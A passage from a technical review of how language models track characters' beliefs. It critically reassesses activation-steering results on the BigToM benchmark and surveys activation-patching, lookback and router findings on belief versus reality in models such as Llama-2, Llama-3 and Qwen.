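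The researchers computed the vectors from Zhu and colleagues' forward belief training stories and evaluated them on Zhu's test stories. Base models often don't follow instructions, so the researchers ranked the two answers by the probability the model gave them instead of reading generated text. This avoids the invalid answers that complicated the results for Mistral-7B.

The table shows the Llama-2 results. Each cell gives true-belief, false-belief and joint accuracy in percent. ITI stands for inference-time intervention and CAA for contrastive activation addition.

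| Model | Steering | Forward belief | Forward action | Backward belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 44 / 44 / 44 | 44 / 44 / 44 | 44 / 44 / 44 |
| | ITI | 44 / 44 / 44 | 54 / 54 / 54 | 54 / 54 / 54 |
| | CAA | 66 / 71 / 54 | 66 / 57 / 54 | 60 / 74 / 54 |
| 7B-chat | None | 56 / 56 / 55 | 69 / 55 / 37 | 56 / 56 / 55 |
| | ITI | 58 / 58 / 57 | 69 / 55 / 37 | 58 / 60 / 57 |
| | CAA | 70 / 72 / 57 | 69 / 67 / 53 | 66 / 84 / 57 |
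| 13B | None | 52 / 44 / 35 | 59 / 50 / 37 | 46 / 49 / 33 |
| | ITI | 52 / 45 / 35 | 64 / 61 / 46 | 48 / 59 / 42 |
| | CAA | 85 / 88 / 66 | 71 / 69 / 55 | 75 / 92 / 59 |
| 13B-chat | None | 84 / 56 / 47 | 78 / 51 / 38 | 72 / 48 / 31 |
| | ITI | 84 / 65 / 59 | 78 / 58 / 47 | 72 / 60 / 48 |
| | CAA | 97 / 94 / 91 | 80 / 71 / 54 | 97 / 94 / 87 |
| 70B | None | 90 / 87 / 78 | 93 / 52 / 48 | 73 / 53 / 32 |
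| | ITI | 90 / 90 / 78 | 94 / 55 / 50 | 77 / 58 / 37 |
| | CAA | 99 / 97 / 95 | 94 / 80 / 73 | 94 / 92 / 83 |
| 70B-chat | None | 69 / 75 / 56 | 86 / 56 / 52 | 63 / 59 / 52 |
| | ITI | 69 / 76 / 59 | 86 / 56 / 52 | 63 / 60 / 54 |
| | CAA | 92 / 97 / 89 | 87 / 75 / 60 | 88 / 92 / 80 |

These numbers did not change between the 2024 workshop paper and the version published in the Findings of EMNLP 2025. For the published version, Bortoletto and colleagues added a check in which they trained probes on shuffled labels, and a steering experiment on stories where nothing relevant changes. In the workshop paper they reported using McNemar's test, which compares two sets of answers to the same questions. In the published version they reported a t-test instead, yet the Llama-2 results that appear in both versions have the same significance asterisks.

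The asterisks marking significant gains are not much help. Llama-2-13B-chat's gain from 78% to 80% on forward action has one, but its gain from 72% to 97% on backward belief does not. BigToM has 200 stories per condition, so a two-point gain is about four stories and could easily be chance.

### A new setting for every score

For Mistral-7B, true-belief accuracy dropped whenever false-belief accuracy rose noticeably. No score drops in the Llama-2 table, possibly because of how Bortoletto and colleagues selected the scores. An appendix lists the α and layer behind each score, and these often differ between the true-belief, false-belief and joint scores of the same model on the same task. The options included an α of 0, which means no steering, so if each cell reports the best result across settings, no score can be lower than the unsteered one.

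Most rows therefore don't describe a single steered model. For Llama-2-13B on forward belief, the true-belief score of 85% came from layer 12 and the false-belief score of 88% from layer 14. A model with both scores would miss at most 15% of the stories in one version and 12% in the other, so it would get at least 73% right in both, but the joint score in the table is 66%. Switching between the two layers isn't possible in practice, because it would require knowing beforehand whether the character's belief was false.

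Bortoletto and colleagues do not mention using a separate set of stories to choose the layer and α for their contrastive vectors. They chose different settings for true and false beliefs, which suggests that they based the choice on test scores. Their code could show whether they did, but their repository, last updated in August 2025, contains only a README marked "Under construction".

Llama-2-7B gives a rough idea of how much this could inflate the scores. Its listed layers run from the first to the last, and the nonzero values of α across all the models are 1, 1.5 and 2. If the researchers tried every combination on Llama-2-7B, they tested 96 settings. Suppose none of these had any effect and the scores varied independently with a standard error of five points, which is about right for 100 stories. The best score would still be around 12 points above the average. The real inflation is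 probably smaller, because all the settings share the same stories and so their scores vary together.

That is enough to cast doubt on gains of ten points, but not on the largest ones. Llama-2-13B-chat on forward belief is the only one of the 36 combinations of model and task for which all three scores come from one setting, layer 12 with an α of 1. True-belief accuracy rose from 84% to 97%, false-belief accuracy from 56% to 94%, and joint accuracy from 47% to 91%. A push towards either state of the milk would have lowered true-belief or false-belief accuracy, and choosing the luckiest setting can't plausibly add 44 points to joint accuracy.

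The other joint scores are more trustworthy than the separate ones because each comes from a single setting. Llama-2-70B answered 95% of the stories correctly in both versions, so it must have answered at least 95% correctly in each version with that same vector.

### Scores that one letter could produce

Before steering, Llama-2-7B scored 44% in all three tasks on true beliefs, on false beliefs and on joint accuracy, which requires getting both versions of a story right. Pythia-1B, Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B had the same nine scores. Because the three scores match within each task, each model got each story right in both versions or in neither. Always naming the actual state or always naming the earlier state would not produce this pattern, since either rule gives a joint accuracy of zero.

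Always choosing the same letter would produce these matching scores, provided that the right answer has the same letter in both versions of a story. If one letter is right in 44% of the stories, a model that always chooses it scores 44, 44 and 44, while always choosing the other letter gives 56, 56 and 56. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 56, 56 and 55 on forward and backward belief without steering. Bortoletto and colleagues don't describe how they ordered the options, and their printed example lists them in the same order for both versions, which would put the two right answers under different letters. Still, it is hard to see what else would make four models agree on all nine scores.

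A model that ignores the story normally has low joint accuracy. With the letters arranged like this, however, a model that always chose the same letter would be expected to score 56%, so that would be the baseline for judging a steered model, instead of the 25% expected from guessing. Of the 36 joint scores with contrastive steering, 26 lie between 53% and 60%. Inference-time intervention brought six models to exactly 54, 54 and 54 on at least one task, close to the 56 expected from a fixed letter.

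The layers at which the vectors were added support the same conclusion. In Bortoletto and colleagues' own probing experiments, the protagonist's belief became readable only in the middle layers. Yet the joint scores of Llama-2-7B, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B on forward belief all come from vectors added at the first layer. Llama-2-7B's false-belief scores of 71% and 74% come from the last layer, after which the model does little more than convert the activation into token probabilities, so a vector added there works much like a fixed bonus for certain tokens.

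Eight of the nine joint scores above 60% come from the 13B and 70B Llama-2 models, using vectors from layers 12 to 19, where a belief could plausibly be represented and many layers remain to process it. Bortoletto and colleagues asked for the answer as an option letter followed by text. A preference for one letter can't account for scores of 91% or 95%, but it may have contributed to the gains, because a strong preference lowers a model's score and steering could raise it merely by weakening that preference.

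A steering vector can pick up a preference for one answer letter if the positive endings in its contrastive pairs carry that letter more often than the other, as in the worked example. It is unclear from the paper whether the endings in these pairs carried letters at all. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses a stricter procedure. The researchers fix the direction, layer, token position and α before they test any answer format, then compare the steering vector with random vectors of the same length. Bortoletto and colleagues' steering tables have no random-direction control.

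Bortoletto and colleagues tested steering on stories where nothing relevant changes, such as the one in which a musician starts playing. This experiment could have shown whether steering leaves other answers intact. They report that steering improved the scores of all 12 models. But all 24 accuracies, with and without steering, are identical to those for true beliefs in the main results, and so are the layers and strengths. Twelve models are very unlikely to match to the last digit on two different sets of stories, so the table may contain the wrong numbers by mistake. Until someone reruns the experiment, its reported results can't be used as evidence about side effects.

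### Does the method need no probe?

For Llama-2-70B, inference-time intervention requires a probe for each of 5,120 attention heads, while contrastive activation addition requires 80 averages, one per layer. Contrastive activation addition therefore takes less computation, but someone still has to label the endings and search for a layer and a strength. Inference-time intervention also uses its probes to choose a few heads from thousands. Contrastive activation addition requires choosing a layer instead, and trying out layers on the test stories fits the method to those stories more directly than ranking heads by probe accuracy does.

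The two methods in the table differ both in the direction they add, probe weights or a difference of averages, and in where they add it, selected heads or the whole residual stream. Inference-time intervention can also use a difference of averages, which gave Li and colleagues their best truthfulness scores. Adding average differences to selected heads, and probe weights to the residual stream, would show which of the two changes matters.

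Inference-time intervention may also have used a poor direction. Zhu and colleagues got their large effects from a four-class probe. Bortoletto and colleagues describe only probes for the protagonist's and the oracle's labels, and don't specify which of these they steered along. If it was the protagonist's, the weak results are to be expected from the Mistral-7B experiment. In a third of the Llama-2 cells, the best strength they found for inference-time intervention was zero. These cells include all three forward belief scores for Llama-2-7B, so those scores of 44 are the same as the unsteered scores.

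### Transfer to other tasks

Bortoletto and colleagues' workshop paper claims that contrastive activation addition improves performance "in a more generalisable way" than inference-time intervention. The published version calls the vectors general. All of them come from forward belief stories, so any gain on the other two tasks is a form of transfer. These are the average gains in joint accuracy across the six Llama-2 models, in percentage points, calculated from the results above:

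| Steering | Forward belief | Forward action | Backward belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITI | 2.8 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| CAA | 22.8 | 15.5 | 28.8 |

Contrastive steering gained more than inference-time intervention on every task, but this doesn't show that it transfers better. Relative to each method's gain on forward belief, inference-time intervention did at least as well as contrastive steering on the other tasks. Bortoletto and colleagues also don't make clear whether the probes for inference-time intervention came from forward belief stories alone, as the contrastive vectors did.

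"One vector for three tasks" is also not strictly accurate, because each layer has its own vector and no model's three joint scores all came from the same layer. Llama-2-70B comes closest, with an α of 1.5 for all three tasks, in layer 18 for forward belief and forward action and in layer 19 for backward belief. Vectors from neighbouring layers are probably similar, so this is reasonable evidence that one direction can help with all three tasks. With a single setting for both belief tasks, Llama-2-70B-chat reached joint scores of 89% on forward belief and 80% on backward belief.

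The backward belief scores are surprisingly high. With steering, Llama-2-13B-chat answered 97% of the true-belief versions and 94% of the false-belief versions correctly, well above the scores of Gandhi and colleagues' human participants. Its joint score of 87% is more than twice the 40% that Zhu and colleagues list for GPT-4. The human errors seemed to reflect ambiguity in the stories, which a better grasp of beliefs shouldn't remove. Perhaps the steered model relied on a stock association between actions and beliefs, or on a pattern in the wording of the correct options. The scoring method could also have raised the results, since ranking two answers by probability is easier than writing one out. Running the same vector with reworded options would test whether the model relied on the wording.

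### Later use of the method

Independent tests of these results are scarce. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) applied contrastive activation addition to a newer model, Gemma-3-4B, and report a rise from 32.5% to 46.7% on 1,000 forward belief scenarios. Bortoletto and colleagues also found improvements, in models from a different family, but their largest gains came from models at least three times the size of Gemma-3-4B, so this study doesn't test those gains. A direct replication would use one layer and one α, chosen on separate stories, for every score, and would present the options in both orders.

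## Swapping internal states between stories

In an interchange intervention, researchers replace part of a model's activation on one story with the same part from another, so the change depends on both stories, whereas a steering vector is the same for every story. They use these swaps mainly to find out what information an activation carries. Several swaps that changed answers about beliefs turned out to act on something less specific than a belief, such as which of two states the story mentions first, or a colour that the model reports whether the question is about a belief or reality.

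Swaps are much less useful for correcting a model, because they need a second story with a suitable answer. Nearly all the experiments below start from questions the model already answers correctly.

### Replacing instead of adding

The experimenter runs the model on a donor story and saves its activation at one layer and one token. The experimenter then runs the model on the original story, replaces the activation at the same layer and the corresponding token with the saved one, and lets the computation continue. This method is also called activation patching. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) applies it to Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B to study questions about what one character thinks another believes.

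Replacing a whole activation changes everything the model has computed for that token up to that layer. To find out which part matters, researchers replace only the part that lies in a chosen subspace, a small set of directions:

h_new = P h_donor + (I − P) h_original

P is a projection, which keeps the part of a vector inside the subspace and removes the rest, and I − P does the opposite. The same formula can be written as

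h_new = h_original + P(h_donor − h_original)

A swap therefore also adds a vector, but one that the experimenter recomputes for every pair of stories. Suppose that an activation has two numbers, and that the first is 1 when the model is about to answer "oat milk" and −1 when it is about to answer "almond milk". The donor has a 1 there. Swapping in the donor's first number and adding the fixed vector (2, 0) then have these effects:

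| Original activation | After the swap | After adding (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 4) | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |
| (1, 6) | (1, 6) | (3, 6) |

Both methods turn "almond milk" into "oat milk". In the second row, the answer was already "oat milk", so the swap changes nothing. The fixed vector still pushes the first number to 3, a value that doesn't normally occur with either answer. Swaps avoid some of the side effects of pushing an activation too far, but mixing parts of two activations can still create a combination the model never produces by itself.

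If adding a vector changes the model's answer from "almond milk" to "oat milk", the vector may represent oat milk, the first state in the story, Noor's point of view or the letter of an option. A swap can distinguish these possibilities if the donor story is chosen so that each one predicts a different answer.

### Bob's beer and Carla's coffee

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) chose donors this way to trace how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers belief questions. They wrote a new set of stories, CausalToM, because changing one detail of a BigToM story often makes the rest incoherent. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers "coffee".

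In the donor story, Carla and her cup come first, and the drinks are new, so the answer to the same question is "tea". The researchers replaced the original story's activation at the last token before the answer with the donor story's. If the donor activation already contains the answer, the model should output "tea". If it contains only a reference to the first drink in the story, the model should retrieve the first drink in the original story and output "beer", which is the wrong answer in both stories.

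Swapping states at layers 34 to 52 of the model's 80 layers made it answer "beer", while swapping them after layer 56 made it answer "tea" in all 80 cases. At the last token, the model therefore first holds a reference to the answer's position and holds the answer itself only in later layers.

Prakash and colleagues call this process a lookback. The model gives each character, object and state an ordering ID, a label for whether it came first or second. The token for each drink also receives the labels of the character and object that go with it. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, attention heads match the labels of both to those stored with the drinks and retrieve the matching drink's own label, "second". Another lookback then uses that label to retrieve the word "coffee".

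A third lookback handles what the characters can see. When the story includes a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", the model creates a label for that relation and uses it while processing the question. The researchers also tested this on BigToM by swapping activations between stories that differ in whether the belief is true or false. The swap should make the model give the other, incorrect answer. Replacing the activations of the sentence about what the character saw changed the answer up to about layer 17, and replacing those of the question changed it after layer 26. Between those layers, the answer changed only when they replaced both, as a lookback from the question to the earlier sentence would require.

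These swaps address the worry that a probe may find information that the model doesn't use. In Llama-3-70B, the state computed from "does not see" affects the answer. The evidence is weaker for the models in the steering experiments, because Prakash and colleagues chose models that answered over 80% of CausalToM questions correctly, and analysed only the questions that the model got right. Llama-2-13B, which improved under contrastive steering, got 33% right when the story did not mention what the characters could see, and 12% when it did. The CausalToM prompt also states the rule that characters form beliefs only about what they do or observe, which makes the task easier than BigToM in one respect.

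The ordering IDs suggest that a direction could raise false-belief accuracy without representing anybody's belief. In BigToM's false-belief stories, the correct answer is always the state that the story mentions first, so a direction that made the model look up the first of two states would be enough. The joint-belief direction could overlap with such a direction. Testing it on stories that describe the present state before the earlier one would help to distinguish the two.

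Prakash and colleagues also found that the model encodes the same kind of information in different subspaces for CausalToM and BigToM. For example, the last token holds a reference to the correct state at similar layers in both, but along different directions. They describe the BigToM results as preliminary. If the finding is right, a vector that works on one set of stories could fail on another even though the model solves both in the same way.

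### Telling Noor's story as "you"

Aoki and Kawahara (2025), in *Testing Simulation Theory in LLMs’ Theory of Mind*, tested whether a model represents a character's situation as if it were the model's own. According to simulation theory in psychology, people work out what someone else thinks by imagining themselves in that person's place. The researchers edited activations in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, computing a different edit for each story.

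The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite BigToM stories in the second person. The "you" version of the false-belief story leaves out everything Noor doesn't know, so it ends after "you" fill a pitcher with oat milk. The "you" version of the true-belief story keeps the swap and the sentence where "you" see it. For each version, they recorded the residual stream at the last token, once with the answer options in each order, and averaged the two activations to remove information about the option letters.

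The first step fits a matrix W that turns the activation for Noor's false-belief story, xᵢ, into the activation for its "you" version, yᵢ:

W = argmin Σᵢ ‖W xᵢ − yᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term measures how far the predictions are from the real "you" activations, and the second keeps the entries of W small. The researchers set λ to 0.0001.

The second step changes the activation for Noor's story so that W would turn it into ỹᵢ, the activation for the true-belief "you" version:

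x̃ᵢ = argmin ‖W x − ỹᵢ‖² + α‖x − xᵢ‖²

In this equation, α penalises large changes, so a larger α means a weaker edit, the reverse of its role in steering. The solution is

x̃ᵢ = (WᵀW + αI)⁻¹(Wᵀỹᵢ + αxᵢ)

It is easier to interpret in the equivalent form

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + (WᵀW + αI)⁻¹Wᵀ(ỹᵢ − W xᵢ)

The added vector depends on the gap between the intended "you" activation and the one W predicts from the current activation. With single numbers instead of vectors, suppose W = 2, x = 3 and ỹ = 10. The prediction is 6, and x would have to be 5 for it to be 10. With α = 4, x moves to 4, halfway there. A very small α moves x almost to 5, and a very large one leaves it near 3.

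If the model uses the "you" representation to answer questions about Noor, the edit should change its answer from oat milk to almond milk. A control edit targets yᵢ, the false-belief "you" version. If W were perfect, the gap would be zero and the control would change nothing, so any changed answers result from errors in W. These errors could be large, because W has about 67 million entries (8,192 × 8,192) and the researchers fitted it to fewer than 160 stories.

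They report the share of answers that changed under the true-belief edit minus the share that changed under the control edit. The largest difference was 0.23 for Llama and 0.20 for Qwen, both at layer 75 of 80. With about 40 test stories per model, these differences amount to nine stories for Llama and eight for Qwen.

Each maximum is the largest difference across 176 combinations of layer and α. In some combinations the control edit changed more answers than the true-belief edit, by up to 0.10 for Llama and 0.12 for Qwen, which gives a rough idea of how large a difference can arise by chance. The maxima are about twice that size, and several neighbouring settings also gave positive differences, so the effect is probably real. Even so, the maxima are far from 1, which Aoki and Kawahara acknowledge would mean perfect agreement with simulation theory.

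The control doesn't show that the effect comes from taking Noor's perspective. The control edit should be smaller than the true-belief edit, because W was fitted to predict the control edit's target, and a larger edit may change more answers whatever it represents. The model starts with the right answer to a question with two options, so any changed answer counts as a change towards the true belief. An equally large edit towards the "you" version of an unrelated story would be a better test. The two "you" versions also differ in more than belief, since only one describes somebody swapping the milk.

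The late peak suggests that the edit may change the answer directly. In the closely related Llama-3-70B, Prakash and colleagues found that the last token already contains the answer after about layer 59 on BigToM. If the same holds for Llama-3.1-70B, an edit at layer 75 comes too late to affect how the model computes Noor's belief. However, this doesn't explain the differences of up to 0.17 at layer 55 and 0.18 at layer 45 in the Llama results.

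Without any edit, Llama solved 198 of the 200 false-belief stories and Qwen solved 196. Aoki and Kawahara used only the solved stories, and their edits turned right answers into wrong ones. The experiment is therefore evidence about what influences the answer, but it doesn't show an edit correcting a mistake.

### One slot for beliefs and facts

Aoki and Kawahara fitted W to match activations and only afterwards tested whether editing the activations changed answers. Distributed alignment search looks for directions that change answers when swapped. It starts with a random subspace of a few dimensions, swaps the part of the activation inside it between pairs of inputs, and measures how strongly the model favours the donor's answer. It then rotates the subspace to increase that measure, and repeats. The model's weights stay fixed.

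Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, applied this method to short texts about colours, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes a sentence about what Anna thinks, a sentence about what is really true, or just "The cup is". They randomised the order of the two statements so that the model could not succeed by always repeating the last colour.

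They first targeted the part of the activation that holds the colour, which they call the value slot. They trained one subspace to control answers about Anna's belief and another to control answers about reality, then tested each on the other kind of question. They measured transfer as a subspace's effect on the other kind of question divided by its effect on its own kind. For example, if swapping the belief subspace changed 90% of belief answers and 81% of reality answers to the donor's colour, the transfer would be 0.9, ignoring a small correction for random subspaces.

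| Model | Transfer between belief and reality |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.95 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.87 |

A random subspace achieved about 0.03. With materials instead of colours, transfer in Qwen2.5-14B was 0.94. The directions that control Anna's supposed belief about the colour are therefore almost as good at controlling the cup's supposed colour.

This is a serious problem for interpreting belief steering. A vector in the slot that pushes the model towards "oat milk" would make it more likely to say that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, and also that the pitcher really does contain it. Researchers who counted only belief answers would see higher false-belief accuracy whether or not the answer about the pitcher also changed. The BigToM steering experiments didn't include questions about the actual state of the world, so they can't rule this out.

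The value token contains information about whether its colour belongs to a belief or to reality, which a linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct decoded perfectly in layers 1 to 28. But the subspace that controls the colour in the answer transfers between the two kinds of question. So a direction found by a probe can have a different function from one found by swapping, even at the same token.

The texts about Anna state her belief outright, whereas readers of Noor's story have to infer hers. To compare stated and inferred beliefs, Steele and colleagues used texts in which Carol sees Anna paint a cup blue but doesn't see Ben paint it red. In the base models, a subspace trained on either kind of belief also controlled the other, with transfer of 0.74 to 0.97. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, transfer was 0.89 from inferred to stated beliefs but only 0.47 from stated to inferred. The slot results may therefore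 apply to Noor's story, but less reliably in chat models, the kind that Zhu and colleagues steered.

### A router for the question

If the model uses the same slot for beliefs and facts, something else must determine which of the two colours it reports. Steele and colleagues found a second subspace at the last token of the question, which they call the router. It selects between "frames", which here are the character's belief and reality.

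The experiment used donors with a different object and colour to show that the router carries a frame and not a colour. Suppose the original text says that Anna believes the cup is blue when it is really red, and ends in "The cup is". The models usually complete this with the real colour, red. The donor might be a text in which somebody believes that a bowl is green. Swapping part of the donor's activation into the original changes the answer to "green" if it transfers a colour, and to "blue" if it transfers the belief frame.

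After the swap, the answer changed to the believed colour in the original text, never the donor's colour, in all 90 test cases for each model. Swaps that carried the reality frame worked equally well in the other direction. Belief and reality have separate routers. Using the wrong one recovered at most 0.16 of the effect in the main comparison of Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, and at most 0.20 in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. Both are below the 0.30 limit that the researchers set before they ran Mistral and OLMo-2.

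When the researchers deleted the belief router's directions from OLMo-2's activations, without substituting anything from a donor story, the model's accuracy on belief questions fell from 0.956 to 0, and it tended to give the real colour instead. Deleting the reality router lowered accuracy on reality questions from 1.000 to 0.022. Deleting a random subspace of the same size, or a router from the wrong position, changed very little. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same drop, but its belief accuracy started at only 0.60.

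A belief direction could thus act on either the slot or the router, with different effects on BigToM. Pushing the slot towards "oat milk" would cause errors on true-belief stories, while switching the router to Noor's frame would not, because her belief matches reality in those stories. A vector that improved false-belief answers through the router could raise joint accuracy without lowering true-belief accuracy. Researchers have yet to test whether the joint-belief direction, or any of the contrastive vectors, overlaps with either subspace.

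The comparison with Noor's story has limits. All the router tests used stated beliefs, so they don't show that the same router operates when the model must infer a belief from what a character saw. The texts came from a handful of templates, and almost all the answers were colours. The test items were new combinations of names, objects and colours in the same sentence patterns, although a router trained on "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced" in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Base models needed worked examples before they answered reality questions reliably.

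One control also failed. If a question already asks for a belief, swapping in the belief frame from another text should change nothing, as in the second row of the worked example. In Qwen, the swap partly disrupted the answer, which Steele and colleagues attribute to donor texts that produce slightly unusual activations in such questions. In Mistral, the answer stayed the same 0.667 of the time, but it also did so 0.633 of the time after a random swap, so the test was uninformative. The router swaps evidently transfer something besides the frame, at least in Qwen.

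### A fitted subspace may not be the model's own

Distributed alignment search chooses a subspace because swapping it changes the answer. With enough freedom, the search could combine some of the many directions that affect a model's output into a subspace that produces the desired answers but doesn't correspond to a step in the model's normal computation. Steele and colleagues cite Sutter and colleagues (2025), who argue that researchers can align any network with any algorithm if they may use arbitrarily complex mappings. Researchers would then learn very little about the network from a successful swap.

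Steele and colleagues reply that their mapping is much more restricted, since it can only pick out a few orthogonal directions. They also compare every effect with that of a random subspace and test the subspaces on items they didn't use for training. Their main argument is that the subspaces show patterns that training did not select for. The belief subspace also controlled reality answers, although its training didn't reward this. The two routers could have overlapped or worked for each other's questions, but they mostly did neither.

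The deletion experiment is the strongest part of the reply. It inserts nothing from another text, so the drop from 0.956 to 0 can't come from an inserted activation that happens to trigger the right output. It shows that OLMo-2 needs those directions to answer belief questions in the usual way. Deletion can still damage a computation that only passes through them, but the model gave the competing colour instead of a random one, which fits the idea of a switch between frames.

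These arguments make it unlikely that the slot and the router are artifacts of the search, at least for the short colour texts. They are weaker evidence about whether the model would use the same subspaces in a longer story. Prakash and colleagues found that subspaces differed between CausalToM and BigToM, so it might not.

The lookback account and the router account describe different parts of the computation. Steele and colleagues think an inferred belief reaches the slot through the lookback, whereas a stated belief goes there directly. They suggest that their router may be close to the reference that starts a lookback, but they have not tested this. To test it, they would need to swap states inside the matching step of the attention heads, whereas they swapped states in the residual stream.

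### Portraits, photographs and the past

A router for Anna's belief may not be specific to beliefs. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a companion paper from the same month, examines other contexts in which an object's colour can differ from its real one. A cup may be blue in reality but green in a painting, in a film, yesterday, or "if things were different". The researchers trained a subspace to control one such context and applied it unchanged to the others.

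Transfer averaged 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B, on a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is the subspace's effect on the context it was trained on. The threshold for calling the mechanism shared, set in advance, was 0.7, so Qwen and Falcon only just passed. Paintings were a partial exception, since subspaces trained on them transferred less well. Beliefs did not stand out from the other contexts.

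Qwen2.5-3B is a doubtful model for drawing conclusions about belief. In their paper on belief, Steele and colleagues found that it could not reliably distinguish a belief from a conflicting reality, and that worked examples made its belief answers worse. The transfer results are more convincing as evidence about contexts such as paintings and the past than about belief.

Sahin's (2026) Dartmouth undergraduate thesis, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, reports similar evidence from false-belief tasks in a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It compared stories about a character's outdated belief with stories about an outdated photograph. The photograph stories involve nobody's perspective, only a picture that still shows the original scene after something has changed. A group of attention heads in the middle layers tracked whether the initial representation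 differed from the current state of the world. These heads affected the answer in both kinds of story, and a separate group in later layers retrieved the answer.

Sahin concludes that the model may solve false-belief tasks with a general mechanism for detecting when a representation no longer matches reality. This mechanism would work for the question about Noor, because her belief is an outdated representation. If the model does use it, steering along a "belief direction" could also change answers about photographs. Photograph stories would therefore be a useful control for steering experiments, and researchers could build them from BigToM's template.

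### A fixed vector and a learned swap compared

The companion paper also compares the two kinds of intervention on the same task. Steele and colleagues computed a steering vector for Qwen2.5-3B as the average difference between activations for the painting context and for reality, much as in contrastive activation addition. Adding it changed the model's answer to the colour in the painting in 48% of cases. They also tested 20 random vectors of the same length, choosing the best steering strength for each, as they had for the real vector. The random vectors changed between 16% and 58% of the answers, with an average of 40%, so the steering vector's result was within the range for random vectors.

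Swapping worked much better with a learned subspace. The figures are the share of answers that changed to the painting's colour:

| What the researchers swapped | Share changed |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 0.583 |
| The average-difference direction | 0.583 |
| One learned direction | 0.883 |
| Two learned directions | 0.967 |
| Four learned directions | 1.000 |

Swapping along a random direction already changed the answer in a fraction 0.583 of cases, because the donor's activation also carries the colour from the painting. The learned subspace therefore contributes the increase from 0.583 to 1. In a separate check with donors of a different colour, the answer changed to the painting colour in the original text, and the donor's colour appeared in at most 13% of cases. This supports the claim that the learned subspace mostly carries the frame.

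The experiment doesn't refute the steering results on BigToM. It used a small model and a different task. It also added the vector at layer 34 of 36, while the best contrastive vectors for the larger Llama-2 models were in earlier layers. A random disturbance couldn't plausibly produce a gain as large as Llama-2-13B-chat's on forward belief. But the comparison shows how misleading one random vector can be. In another part of the experiment, three random vectors tested under identical conditions changed between 2% and 57% of the answers. Zhu and colleagues report only one score for the random direction in each condition.

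Swaps that always change one answer may not change conclusions that depend on it. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a sorting rule under which green and blue objects go to Anna and red and brown ones go to Ben. Swaps in a subspace trained on the reported colour changed that colour every time but never changed who received the object. Swaps in a different subspace changed the recipient every time and the reported colour in 32% of cases. The two answers were less separable in Falcon3-3B, where swaps in the colour subspace also changed the recipient in 49% of cases.

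BigToM has a similar pair of tasks, forward belief and forward action. A vector that changes a model's answer to say that Mei, the pearl diver, believes the oyster holds a pearl might not change its prediction of what she will do. Steering raised Mistral-7B's joint accuracy much less on forward action than on forward belief, though it used a separate direction for each task. Swapping activations between the two versions of Mei's story and asking both questions after each swap would show whether the model uses the belief it reports to predict her action.

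## Tests on other tasks, video and dialogue

If the joint-belief direction represents what a character believes, it should also help with questions and stories that weren't used to find it. Zhu and colleagues tested this on the other two BigToM tasks and on a second set of stories. False-belief accuracy rose by 7 to 16 points in every test. This is still weak evidence that the direction represents belief, because in the new tests, as in the original, the right answer when a character's belief is false is the one that fits the earlier state.

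Another group used the same method on models that take video as input, with new directions for each model. Two more groups worked on negotiation and persuasion, and they trained parts of the model instead of adding a fixed vector.

### Forward belief directions on other questions

In their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained separate probes for each BigToM task. For the transfer test, they reused the directions from the forward belief task to steer the model on the forward action and backward belief tasks. Each cell gives true-belief, false-belief and joint accuracy.

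| Task and model | Unsteered | Random | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward action, Mistral-7B | 0.92 / 0.30 / 0.26 | 0.93 / 0.31 / 0.26 | 0.90 / 0.40 / 0.33 |
| Forward action, DeepSeek-7B | 0.77 / 0.48 / 0.31 | 0.76 / 0.42 / 0.29 | 0.75 / 0.57 / 0.37 |
| Backward belief, Mistral-7B | 0.91 / 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.90 / 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.73 / 0.38 / 0.22 |
| Backward belief, DeepSeek-7B | 0.64 / 0.50 / 0.29 | 0.65 / 0.47 / 0.32 | 0.57 / 0.57 / 0.28 |

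On forward action, the borrowed directions worked about as well as directions from forward action probes. Mistral-7B reached a joint accuracy of 0.33 with the borrowed directions, compared with 0.31 with the task's own, and DeepSeek-7B reached 0.37, compared with 0.39. True-belief accuracy fell by only two points in both models.

Steering worked less well on the backward belief task. Mistral-7B gained 16 points on false beliefs but lost 18 on true beliefs, so it gave slightly fewer right answers overall. Its joint accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.22, far short of the 0.41 it reached with the task's own directions. DeepSeek-7B gained 7 points on false beliefs and lost 7 on true beliefs, and its joint accuracy didn't improve.

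Some of these gains are uncertain, judging by the effects of the random vectors. On forward action, one random vector lowered DeepSeek-7B's false-belief accuracy by 6 points, while the one in the main experiment lowered it by 1. The transferred direction's gain of 9 points is not much larger than that 6-point change.

The three tasks are also more alike than their names suggest, because their stories share one template. In the story of Mei, the pearl diver, a direction that favoured the pearl because it came first would help the model answer the questions about her belief and her next action, even if it didn't represent what she believes.

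### The belt in the bathtub

ToMi is a more demanding test because its stories look quite different from BigToM's. They are lists of short sentences, some of them irrelevant. In one story, Evelyn and Owen enter a cellar where a belt is in the bathtub, Elizabeth loves the apple, Evelyn leaves, and Owen moves the belt to an envelope. The model has to say where Evelyn will look for the belt. Unlike BigToM, ToMi also has some second-order questions, which ask what one character thinks another believes.

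Zhu and colleagues steered Mistral-7B in the same heads and along the same directions as on BigToM's forward belief task. The scores are percentages:

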